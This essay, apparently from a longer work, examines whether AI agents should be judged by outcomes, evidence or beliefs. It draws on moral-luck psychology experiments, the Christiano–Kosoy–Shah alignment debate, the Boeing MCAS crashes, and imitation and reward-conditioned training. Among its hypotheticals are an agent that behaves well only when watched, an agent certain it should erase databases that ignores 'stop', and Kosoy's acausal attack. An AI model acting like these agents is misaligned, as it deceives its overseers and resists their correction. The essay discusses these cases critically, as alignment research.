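People who deny that results affect blame have to explain why results seem to matter. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the epistemic argument, is that we rarely know how committed someone was to a plan, and success is some evidence of commitment. If we knew that a murderer and someone who tried to kill but failed were equally determined, we might stop treating them differently. Another explanation is that we confuse blame with other feelings that are appropriate.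 Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect him to feel something that a bystander wouldn't, and perhaps to want to do something for the family, but this doesn't mean he did anything wrong.

Critics object that if a negligent driver who kills a child ought to blame himself more than one who was lucky, it's unclear why the rest of us shouldn't blame him more too. People also seem to think that he *is* more blameworthy, not only that he ought to feel worse. Henning Jensen's compromise is that the two drivers are equally culpable, but we have practical reasons to treat them differently. Everyone takes some risks, and blaming people fully for every careless moment would demand an impossible standard of care.

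Zimmerman applies his view to circumstances as well. He holds that someone who left Germany for Argentina, but would freely have committed a collaborator's crimes had he stayed, is just as blameworthy as the collaborator, although he is not to blame for anything in particular. By this reasoning, the hostile agent that gave drug A is as blameworthy as if it had killed John, provided it is the kind of thing we can blame.

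That may sound extreme as a view about people. One objection is that there may be no fact about what a person would have done in a very different life. This is less of a problem for software, because developers can run another copy of the agent in a situation where it thinks nobody is watching, although a capable agent might recognise the test. Whatever developers think about blame, they have good reason to care what the agent would have done unobserved, because it may be unobserved next time.

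### Judging a decision by its result

Even people who think results shouldn't count find it hard to ignore them. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and their results. In one, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it.

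The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from −3 for "incorrect and inexcusable" to 3 for clearly correct. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Over all the matched pairs, a good result added 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether results ought to affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the ratings of those seven showed the same bias.

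The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Another of the experiments ruled this out by using bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and 40 people rated his choice from −30 to 30:

| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The bet | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The bet | He won nothing | −6.5 |
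| $200 | The bet would have lost | 15.1 |
| $200 | The bet would have won | 9.3 |

Baron and Hershey asked people to rate the quality of a man's thinking when he chose between options whose outcomes depended on a wheel. Whichever option he chose, people rated the choice higher when it turned out to be the best one. We would expect this if they were using the fact-relative standard, but the wheel's result was not evidence of how well he had thought.

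An experiment with 20 students provides limited evidence. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer and colleagues repeated it with 692 people recruited online, using a preregistered design. They found that outcomes affected how people rated the quality of decisions.

It isn't always a mistake to judge a decision by its result. As Baron and Hershey explain, if we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision. Suppose that 99% of doctors in Jill's position give drug A and the other 1% gamble on B or C. If we know only that John died, the probability that his doctor gambled is:

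(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

So the hospital would be right to investigate. But once it learns that the doctor gave A and that the evidence was evenly balanced, John's death is no further evidence about the quality of her decision. A complete recovery would be stronger evidence against her than his death, because A never cures anyone completely and only a doctor who gambled could have achieved that result.

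### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Results seem to affect judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, describes an experiment that the psychologist Fiery Cushman published in 2008, about Jenny, who is welding a piece of metal in a sculpture class. Different versions of the story separately changed whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought that welding the metal would do it, and whether her partner got burned. Judgments of how wrongly she acted depended on her beliefs and desires and hardly at all on the result, while judgments of blame depended on all three.

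This is nearly the reverse of Moore's view. It suggests that ordinary people are usually not applying the fact-relative standard when they call an act "wrong".

Later research hasn't always found such a clear split. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* found little difference between people's final ratings of wrongness and blame. But the same participants answered both kinds of question and may have treated them as the same.

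Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether outcomes still affect people's judgments when they compare a lucky case and an unlucky one directly. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, believing that he will wait for her. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, and in the other the mother, Beth, returns to find hers standing where she left him. In one group, 196 people each read about only one of the mothers, and in another, 95 people read about both.

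The two middle columns below give the difference between the ratings of Anna and Beth, in standard deviations. The last column gives the share of people who gave the two mothers identical ratings after reading about both.

| Judgment | Difference when people read about one mother | Difference when people read about both | Rated both the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
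| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Once people could compare the mothers, most no longer treated them differently, though over a third still thought they deserved different punishments. Kneer and Machery found much the same in a story about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead. Because a minority still gave different answers, the averages for the lucky and unlucky mothers differed slightly even in the side-by-side version. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* also reports an average difference between lucky and unlucky agents when people judged both.

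Kneer and Machery then investigated why the difference appears when people see only one story. They asked 566 people about the mother's state of mind and the chance of an accident. Readers of the two stories gave similar answers about what she knew and believed, but Anna's readers put the chance of an accident at 59% on average and Beth's at 47%. Anna's readers were also more likely to say she should have realised how dangerous it was. This looks like hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once we know it happened.

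The same bias could easily change a verdict on Jill. If leaving John's skin complaint untreated has a utility of 0, drug A is worth giving as long as the chance of a fatal reaction is below 80/1080, or about 7.4%. The real chance was 0.1%. If learning of John's death makes an investigator think it was 8%, they will calculate A's expected utility as −6.4 and conclude that Jill should have left the complaint untreated.

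An investigator like this may sincerely be trying to judge Jill by her evidence and getting the probability wrong, which doesn't make him an objectivist. So people who judge more harshly after a bad result don't necessarily think results are what matter. Punishment ratings are the exception, because the result still affected them after Kneer and Machery accounted for judgments of probability and negligence.

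### What the experiments say about the right standard

Experiments like these can't show which standard is correct, since most people could be mistaken. But they can show that some of the seemingly obvious judgments philosophers often use to support their theories are less reliable than they look. For example, one argument for objectivism is that Jill might naturally say, "I should have given him B," after learning that B was the cure. But people who know how things turned out are prone to hindsight bias, so what seems natural to say at that point is weaker evidence than it first appears.

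A defender of moral luck could reply that the comparison distorts people's judgments, and that the reaction to a single case may be the one to trust. Someone who sees Anna and Beth side by side will notice that only the result differs, and may apply a principle about fairness that they would never think of when faced with one drowned child. The defender may be right, but people seem to judge Anna more harshly partly because they are mistaken about the risk, and it would be strange to prefer the judgment that includes this mistake.

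The experiments are even less help in deciding whether to judge by evidence or by beliefs. Anna and Beth had the same evidence and the same beliefs, so they get the same verdict under both standards. To separate the standards, we would need to compare two doctors who are each 99% sure that drug B is the cure, one because of a good study and the other for no reason.

### Judging machines

People may judge an AI agent differently from a person. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read short stories in which either a human or a machine did the same thing.

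In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half of the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. If everyone dies when the evacuation fails, both options save 5,000 people on average. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version.

When the evacuation failed, people judged the politician much more favourably than the algorithm. They saw the algorithm's choice as more harmful and less moral, and were less likely to say they would have done the same. When the decision-maker took the safe option, people rated the politician and the algorithm about equally. People were also more forgiving of human drivers than of driverless cars in stories about accidents.

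Hidalgo and colleagues sum up the pattern as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the statistical model behind this, in which judgments of machines depended almost entirely on how much harm people saw, while judgments of humans depended on the harm multiplied by how intentional it seemed. If that's right, and John died of a rare reaction to drug A, people would probably judge an AI agent that gave it to him more harshly than they would judge Jill for the same choice.

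The tsunami scenario doesn't perfectly fit the claim that people judge machines by their results. People also preferred the politician to the algorithm when the evacuation succeeded and everyone lived. If they judged machines only by results, the algorithm should have got just as much credit. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern doesn't hold in every case, and stress that they are describing how people judge machines, not recommending it.

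One possible reason people judge humans and machines differently is that they perceive minds differently in the two. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo tested this in *Why people judge humans differently from machines?* by varying how human-like a machine seemed and checking whether people then judged it more as they would judge a person.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports a result that supports the opposite conclusion. Each of 513 participants read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

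Knowledge affected blame by far the most, for the robot as well as for the human and the company. Results had little effect overall, but people blamed the robot less when it caused harm than when it was lucky and caused none. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a disaster, people want to find a human who is really responsible, so they are reluctant to blame a robot. Stuart and Kneer also worry that if robots learn from blame, this pattern could teach them to take greater risks of harming people.

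The evidence for this reversal is weak. It comes from a single story, and the reversal was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution, and then only just (p = 0.047, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). The contrast with Hidalgo and colleagues may come partly from the questions, since someone can think a machine's action was harmful and immoral without thinking the machine is a suitable target for blame. Both sets of results also come from people reading short stories in or before 2021, when hardly anyone had used an AI agent for real work.

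Results can deserve more attention when we judge a machine, because we often know less about how it reached its decision, and Baron and Hershey think results are useful evidence in that situation. If a hospital let one overconfident agent treat a thousand patients like John, about half would die, and the hospital would soon learn that the agent's 99% confidence was baseless. Results can therefore teach us about the agent's judgment, but a patient's survival doesn't mean that the agent chose well in that case. A good record can also mislead, since the hostile agent that gave A under supervision would have an excellent one.

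### When language models are the judges

AI developers often use language models to assess the work of other models, and these judges could have the same bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) catalogues known biases in model judges, including "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. Such a judge would approve of the overconfident agent that cured John, even if the agent's written reasoning contained no evidence for its 99% confidence. Fallacy oversight differs slightly from outcome bias, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on chance the way John's recovery did. But both involve giving credit for a good result despite poor reasoning.

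*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a study by Matsuura and colleagues (2026) in which knowing the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines in a way consistent with hindsight bias. The paper's own experiment compares the probabilities models give before learning a result with those they reconstruct afterwards, with and without an instruction to ignore the result. Asking models for several estimates doesn't reduce bias uniformly.

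Hindsight bias should be easier to prevent in a model judge than in a hospital investigator, who usually knows that the patient died. A developer can give the model Jill's evidence and her prescription and leave out what happened to John.

Hiding the outcome from the judge wouldn't help it assess motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with human participants on stories in which someone either disclosed something or kept quiet. The models' average ratings of moral character correlated with the participants' at 0.90 to 0.95. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the models rated helpful motives 1.13 points higher than the participants did, and competitive motives 1.07 points lower.

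If that generosity extends to AI agents, a model judge could agree with human judges that giving John drug A was a good choice, but be more likely than they are to assume the agent chose it for his sake. That assumption would most benefit the hostile agent that gave A because someone was watching.

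## Whether judging by the AI's own beliefs excuses too much

Under Christiano's definition, an assistant that buys apples when H wanted oranges can still count as aligned, and so can an agent that erases a database because it misread a log. Kosoy objects that there is no natural limit to what can be excused this way. Suppose we make the definition precise by saying that an aligned AI maximizes expected "true reward", where the true reward is whatever the user really wants. If such an AI does something terrible, we can always call it an innocent mistake about the world or the user. Unless we limit what the AI may believe at the start, it could do anything and still meet the definition.

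### A belief to justify any behaviour

The joint score, which averages over the AI's uncertainty about both the world and the user's values, makes this easy to prove:

1. Take any policy π that picks one act in each situation, however destructive those acts are.
2. Imagine a user whose values give a score of 1 if the AI always follows π and 0 if it ever departs from it.
3. Let the AI be certain that its user has these values.
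4. By the AI's own beliefs, π has an expected true reward of 1. No policy can score higher, and any policy that might depart from π scores less.

An AI that is certain the user wants it to erase every database it can reach maximizes expected true reward by erasing them. Asking it to stop won't change its certainty, because Bayes' rule never lowers a credence of 1.

Things can go badly without complete certainty. Suppose that an agent has a credence of 0.999 that a company secretly wants its data erased. If that's true, erasing the data is worth 100 and restoring it is worth 0. If not, erasing is worth −1000 and restoring is worth 100. The company then says "Stop, we need that data." The effect depends on how much likelier the agent thinks the company is to say this if it really wants the data:

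| How much likelier | Credence that the company wants the data erased | Score of erasing | Score of restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 0.999 | 98.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 times | 0.990 | 89.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 times | 0.909 | −0.1 | 9.1 |

An agent that starts with a very bad belief can recover after one sentence from the company if it takes the company's words seriously, but it will carry on if it thinks the company would say "stop" regardless.

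The proof doesn't show that every destructive system is aligned under Christiano's definition. A stone would be maximizing expected true reward if it were certain that the user wanted it to stay still, but a stone has no beliefs. Christiano's definition depends on what a system is actually trying to do, so a saboteur is still misaligned even if we can invent beliefs that would excuse it.

But then we have to tell the saboteur from a confused helper that is certain the company wants its data destroyed, and the two would do the same thing in every situation. Changing what the company wants, which exposed the assistant that bought oranges for a commission, doesn't work here, because the confused helper would never accept that anything had changed. We would have to look inside both systems to tell them apart. And if a credence is only a number that we work out from an agent's choices, as behaviourists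 think, there may be no difference between them.

### Two ways to mean well and cause a disaster

Kosoy gave two examples that don't need such an artificial belief. In the first, an AI called Alpha thinks it might be in a simulation built by Beta, a hostile and extremely capable AI. The user in that simulation would approve of some irreversible act. If Alpha is confident enough that it's in the simulation, it will do the act to help its user. But Alpha is really in our world, where the act is a catastrophe. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because Beta never has to contact Alpha. Beta influences Alpha only through Alpha's reasoning about what Beta might have built.

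The second, less exotic illustration comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by watching what they do. The system needs a model of how people choose, and a bad model can lead it to infer the wrong reward. Suppose Alice enjoys ice cream more than vegetables but eats vegetables because she cares about her health. An assistant assumes that people simply eat what they enjoy, so it treats each of these choices as nine times as likely if she enjoys vegetables more than if she enjoys ice cream more. After five dinners, it has multiplied the odds that she enjoys vegetables more by 9⁵, or 59,049, when it should have learned that she cares about her health. More dinners like these would make it more confident in its mistake, and it would give her broccoli when she asked for a birthday treat.

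A preference for simple explanations doesn't prevent this. We can explain anything a person does by saying that they want exactly that and are perfectly rational, or that they want the opposite and always choose the worst option. Explanations like these fit the behaviour perfectly and are often among the simplest available. So the system needs some assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values, and it can't get these from behaviour alone.

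The harm from a slightly wrong model of human behaviour varies. Researchers have constructed cases in which small errors in the model lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They have also identified reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

Kosoy asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from optimizing something unrelated. Shah answered that the system Kosoy described wasn't intent-aligned, though he acknowledged that the case was fuzzy. This answer is slightly awkward, because the assistant that bought apples was also wrong about what H wanted. The best way to distinguish the two cases is probably by how each assistant responds to correction. The one that bought apples switches to oranges as soon as H mentions them. If Alice says that she loves ice cream and her assistant still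 relies only on her dinners as evidence of her tastes, it's hard to describe it as trying to do what she wants.

### The exchange between Shah and Kosoy

Shah made a similar point about Alpha. He agreed that a well-meaning AI could in theory form a sophisticated plan that was catastrophic for its user. But he thought this would be quite surprising, especially if developers were training the AI to be corrigible (roughly, to accept correction and defer to people). If Alpha can predict that the user would say no and acts anyway, it isn't corrigible, and it would be hard to argue that it's intent-aligned.

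A simple calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose the act scores 100 in a simulation and −1000 in the real world, while a safer alternative scores 80 in both. Asking the user lowers the score by 1 but leads to the right choice. If Alpha is 99% sure that it's in a simulation, acting immediately has an expected score of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1000 = 89, and asking has an expected score of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 80 − 1 = 98.8. Alpha would have to be more than about 99.9% sure for acting immediately to have the higher expected score.

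Kosoy replied that Alpha might fail to predict the user's refusal, because the user would say yes in the world Alpha thinks it's in. The real user might also be manipulated into saying yes. And if we need corrigibility to make Alpha safe, good intentions aren't enough by themselves.

Shah then replied that Kosoy's own approach has the same weakness. A bound on subjective regret, Kosoy's measure of how far an AI falls short of the policy that is best according to the user's beliefs, also depends on the AI's prior. The AI avoids Beta's trap only if that prior rules out the wrong kind of hypothesis, and with such a prior an intent-aligned AI would avoid the trap too. Kosoy accepted this, but thought it showed that the assumptions about the prior were entirely responsible for avoiding the trap. Shah asked whether the same wasn't true of regret bounds.

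Both approaches rely on assumptions, but Kosoy's lists them explicitly, while "trying to do what H wants" gives no list to test. Kosoy wants to describe how the AI learns, write down some assumptions about reality, and prove that an AI that learns this way will have low subjective regret if the assumptions are true. For example, the prior might guarantee that doing nothing, or asking the user a limited kind of question, is safe in the short term. A hypothesis that leads Alpha to act without asking would then fall outside the prior. The theorem can't show that the assumptions are realistic, but it does show which ones are sufficient, and people can then test them using physics, cognitive science and experiments.

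Shah doubted that anyone could write down realistic assumptions about something as complicated as the world. He imagined an engineer who proves that a bridge will stand as long as the forces on it stay below some limit, but the bridge collapses because of resonance, which the engineer hadn't considered. Kosoy answered that resonance follows from the equations of motion, so a proper proof would cover it even if the engineer hadn't thought of it. This is a good answer if the assumptions about outside forces are true, but Shah worried that they often won't be. He thought a non-mathematical assumption, such as that it's safe to let a person think for a day, might be easier to get right.

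Shah's last reply was that the definition never claimed to cover every failure. Christiano's list of errors includes building an unaligned AI by accident, and he is willing to call some errors of an aligned AI "catastrophic mistakes". Shah was concerned with which problem to work on first. He gave an example, with numbers he admitted were made up, in which solving intent alignment reduces the risk of disaster from 10% to 3%, while Kosoy's approach reduces it to 1%. Even then, he argued, researchers could solve intent alignment first and work on the prior afterwards.

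He compared the choice to predicting whether a coin will land heads more often than tails in 21 flips, with the help of a machine. One machine is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. The other never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Trying to build the perfect one, and guessing if you fail, gives the right answer 75% of the time.

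Kosoy wasn't convinced that the easy machine exists. Kosoy listed 14 features of a proposed training scheme, including ways to handle changes in the user's beliefs and preferences, and couldn't tell which ones intent alignment required. Shah thought several would follow automatically if the AI was trying to help. Kosoy also argued that an unlikely risk can be urgent if it's serious enough and would take a long time to solve.

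Shah seems right that Christiano's definition was never meant to guarantee safety. That makes it a poor basis for deciding when to trust a system with something irreversible. Shah's coin example also assumes that errors are small and independent. If the easy machine reported every head as a tail, its errors would all push the answer in the same direction.

### One false belief or many small errors

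A consistent false belief can do as much damage as a bad goal, because every act that depends on it goes wrong in the same way. Random errors are easier to correct. Suppose one agent picks the wrong repair at random 10% of the time, and another always picks the wrong repair for the 10% of databases with an unusual log format. If we run each agent five times on every database and use the majority choice, the first agent's error rate falls to about 0.9%, but the second's stays at 10% because all five runs make the same mistake.

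Recent experiments show signs of both errors that average out and errors that occur together. Smolin and Wilder found variation between one piece of a model's reasoning and the next, which should partly average out over repeated runs. But they could also predict most of a capable model's answers about a case from a single hidden probability. If that probability is wrong, the decisions that depend on it will tend to be wrong together.

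Models' tendency to rate helpful motives more generously than people do is also consistent, so asking the same models more times wouldn't remove it.

None of this involved an AI pursuing a dangerous plan, and a consistent failure doesn't by itself show that an AI has a bad goal. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin looked as if it had the wrong goal. But someone could excuse it by saying that it was trying to do what its trainers wanted and wrongly believed that they wanted it to reach the end of the level. That description is far-fetched for such a simple agent, but it will be less so for a system that can talk about what its users want. We will then need to know how the system responds when someone corrects it.

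### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some people in AI safety cite the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, as a real example of an aligned system that killed people. Boeing designed MCAS to make the plane handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. A sensor on the side of the plane measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

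In October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

On the charitable account, MCAS did what its designers intended, and only its input was false. If the angle really had been so steep, pushing the nose down would have been the right response.

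The details make the software look worse. Each plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor read about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash. Boeing hadn't told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed. They countered it more than 20 times, and each time it started again.

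The pilots' resistance was also evidence that the sensor was broken. Suppose that a steep angle and a broken sensor are equally likely explanations for a high reading, and that pilots fight the software 10% of the time in the first case and 95% of the time in the second. After the pilots fight it once, the probability that the sensor is broken is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. If a human co-pilot kept pushing the nose down after the captain had pulled it up 20 times, we would doubt that the co-pilot was trying to help.

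The verdict on MCAS also depends on what we count as the system, but pushing the nose down was wrong given the facts however we define the system.

| What counts as the system | What it had to go on | Evidence-relative verdict | Belief-relative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software alone | One high reading | Right, if we ignore the pilots' resistance | Right |
| The software and the sensor it used | The air flowing past that sensor | Wrong, because the system misread the air | Right |
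| The software and both sensors | Two readings that couldn't both be true | Wrong | Unclear, because the readings conflict |

The belief-relative standard excuses MCAS for acting on a false sensor reading, so long as we can treat that reading as what the system believed. This holds whether the sensor is outside the system, in which case MCAS was unlucky to receive a false reading, or part of it, in which case the system misperceived the world, much as the database agent misread its log. This is a weakness if we want a standard that requires engineers to add a second sensor.

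Wei Dai raised the same problem about boundaries with an imaginary AI that combines an imitation of a well-meaning person with an extremely capable question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks a question that causes the machine to start pursuing something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation never wanted harm. When Dai asked about the whole system, Shah said it didn't really have a single motivation, but that if he had to choose, he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano said the combined system isn't aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. So even people who like the definition need to know what counts as part of the system before they can apply it.

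MCAS probably wasn't trying to do anything in Christiano's sense. It aimed at something only in the weak sense that it responded to a reading, as a thermostat does. It didn't represent what Boeing or the pilots wanted, and it would have done the same thing if they had wanted something else. Christiano says alignment becomes hard to discuss for a system with very low capabilities, such as an assistant that can't recognize or communicate with H, and MCAS fits that description well. The crashes show that software can follow its design and still kill people. A better test of the definition would be a much more capable autopilot that understood what the pilots wanted but still relied on a broken sensor.

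### Requiring reasonable beliefs

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It also pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never so far that the pilots can't pull it back up. The first change makes the software less likely to act on a false reading, and the other two limit the damage if it does.

We could repair the definition of alignment similarly, by excusing a harmful mistake only if the AI's beliefs were reasonable given its evidence. This blocks the any-policy proof, because no AI could reasonably be certain from its evidence that its user wants every database erased. It also gives the right verdict on the assistant that ignores what Alice tells it about ice cream.

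One drawback is that somebody has to decide which starting beliefs are reasonable, which was already the hard part of Kosoy's problem. Another is that the repaired definition no longer separates motive from ability. A well-meaning assistant that isn't capable enough to read a complicated log correctly would count as misaligned, even though it needs better training in reading logs, not different motives.

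The requirement has a further drawback if the AI has to enforce it itself. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an agent that correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without finding any particular error. The part of the agent that checks its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps believing its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that you aren't justified in believing it.

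Agolli argues that giving up the belief, though it seems the obvious response, can make such an agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad, even if its self-assessment is generally reliable, because the process that decides which conclusions to keep may use information that the self-assessment can't. Suppose the self-assessment rejects 100 conclusions, and 80 of them are wrong. Without a rule requiring it to follow the self-assessment, the agent would drop 76 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones, and keep 18 right ones and 4 wrong ones. A rule that made it drop all 100 would lose those 18 true conclusions to get rid of the 4 false ones.

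Another agent might keep a rejected conclusion because it has overlooked a real mistake. The two agents look the same from outside but need opposite corrections. Rewarding an agent whenever its beliefs and its self-assessment agree doesn't solve this, because the agent could learn to approve of whatever it already believes.

Agolli suggests that an agent should respond to a negative self-assessment by checking more, reporting more cautiously or delaying, without automatically giving up the belief. An agent that is 99% sure of repair B, but suspects it may have misread the log, could stay 99% sure and still try B on a copy of the database first.

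## What the choice of standard means for training and scoring AI systems

Developers apply a standard, often without meaning to, whenever they choose examples for an AI system to copy or decide how to score its work. They often find out afterwards which act was best, but training the system to do that act in Jill's case would teach it to gamble with patients' lives.

### Copying an expert who knows more

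Suppose a developer has the records of an expert who could test which drug would cure each patient. The expert gave drug B to the half of the patients it would cure, drug C to the other half, and drug A to no one. The developer trains an AI system, the student, to predict the expert's choices. But the student can't see the test results, so it can't tell the patients apart.

Imitation learning usually penalizes a student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice, averaged over the examples:

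| Student's policy | Average penalty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| B and C with probability 0.5 each | 0.69 | −450 |
| A with probability 0.1, B and C with 0.45 each | 0.80 | −397 |
| Always A | Infinite | 80 |

Giving drug A is the most sensible policy, but it gets the worst possible penalty because the expert never gave that drug. The best imitator chooses between B and C at random and kills half its patients, even though every choice it learned from was right by the fact-relative standard.

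Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns. They prove that a perfect imitator takes each action with the teacher's average probability over all the states that look the same to the student.

In one of their tasks, an agent faces several doors. The first is worth 1 but opens only with a code, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. The others need no code. One of them, chosen at random each time, is worth 2, and the rest are worth −2. The teacher knows which door is worth 2 and always opens it. A student without this knowledge learns to pick at random from the doors that need no code. With N doors in total, its average reward is:

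−2 × (N − 3) / (N − 1)

This is about −0.67 with four doors and −1.56 with ten, while an agent that had learned the code would always get 1.

The developer could try to fix the student with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy to get more. But the student has learned to ignore the first door, so it would have to unlearn this and then guess the code by chance. If the code had ten digits, a random guess would have a one in ten billion chance of being right. Weihs and colleagues conclude that starting with imitation is worse here than not imitating at all.

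The imitation gap can also make a student slow instead of dangerous. For example, a student might start in the middle of a corridor, with a goal at one end that it can see only from one step away. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, which means going left half the time and right half the time. The student copies those proportions at each step, so it wanders at random until it can see an end. If each end is 20 steps away, the student needs about 381 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking in one direction and turning back if the goal isn't there would take an average of 39.

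Weihs and colleagues addressed this problem by training a second policy to predict the teacher's actions from what the student can see. The student mostly imitates the teacher where that prediction is good, and learns mostly from rewards where it is poor, as it would be for drugs B and C. Across thirteen tasks, this method did better than imitation, reinforcement learning or fixed combinations of the two. A developer can also choose a teacher who knows only what the student will know. Jill is such a teacher, and a student that copied her would always give drug A.

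Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and these people often knew things the model can't work out. Someone who writes down a friend's birthday usually knows the date, but a model that learns to write such sentences will sometimes have to invent it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on facts that were new to it, and its rate of invented answers fell at first but later rose.

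### Copying whatever worked

A developer without an expert could let a system try all three drugs and have it copy the attempts that went best. Suppose the system gives each drug to 100 patients. Drug A scores 80 every time, while B and C each cure 50 patients and kill 50. The result depends on which attempts the developer keeps:

| Attempts kept | What the system learns to give | Expected utility |
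|---|---|---|
| Those that scored 100 | B or C, equally often | −450 |
| Those that scored 80 or more | A half the time, B or C otherwise | −185 |
| Those that scored exactly 80 | Always A | 80 |

The developer gets the best results overall by not requiring the best result in every case. Keeping only complete cures removes drug A from the examples, along with all the deaths that B and C caused. More data wouldn't help, because the developer would discard the deaths in the new data too.

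In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) found this fault in then-popular methods such as the Decision Transformer. These train a model to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. A developer then specifies a high reward, and the system takes the action the model predicts. In a simple gambling task, one action always gave a reward of 1 and the other two were gambles that lost on average. A third of the recorded episodes that ended with a reward of 1 came from a gamble that averaged −2.5, so a model that copied the actions in all the episodes that ended with 1 would average about −0.17, however much data it had.

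The ESPER method sorts episodes into groups that carry no information about how chance events turned out, then labels each episode with its group's average reward. In Jill's case, each drug could be its own group, with averages of 80, −450 and −450. A system that targets the highest average gives drug A.

Paster and colleagues compared the methods on the gambling task, the game Connect Four against an opponent that moved partly at random, and the puzzle game 2048. The highest possible average was 1 in each. CQL is an older method that estimates the value of each action:

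| Task | Copying by actual reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Copying by actual reward beat CQL at Connect Four, so the fault isn't always disastrous. Most standard tests at the time involved little or no randomness, which helped hide the fault, because a series of actions that worked once will work again when nothing is random.

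These systems are old by 2026 standards, but a developer who trains a language model only on its successful attempts can make the same mistake. This is fairly safe for mathematical proofs, since a correct proof doesn't depend on luck. It's riskier for database repairs. If the developer keeps only the attempts that restored every record, the training data will include successful gambles on repairs B and C but no examples of an agent choosing repair A.

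### Why averaging works

Reinforcement learning also uses actual results, but it can take the failures into account. Suppose a system treats many patients and receives as its reward V(a, s), the true value of giving drug a to a patient in state s. Let μ(s) be the share of training cases in state s, o(s) what the system can observe in that state, and π(a | o) the probability that it gives drug a after observing o.

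1. The average reward is Σ μ(s) × π(a | o(s)) × V(a, s), summed over all states and acts.
2. The system can't treat two states differently if they look the same to it. So we can group the states by observation and write the average as Σ μ(o) × π(a | o) × [Σ μ(s | o) × V(a, s)]. The sum in brackets runs over states, and the outer sum runs over observations and acts.
3. The best policy therefore chooses, for each observation, the act with the largest sum in brackets.

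That sum is the evidence-relative formula, with the training frequencies μ(s | o) in place of P(s). All Jill's patients look alike, and B cures half of them, so the sums are 80 for A and −450 for B and C. The system learns to give A, although every reward it received depended on what actually happened to a patient. Nobody had to estimate a probability or judge whether a decision was reasonable.

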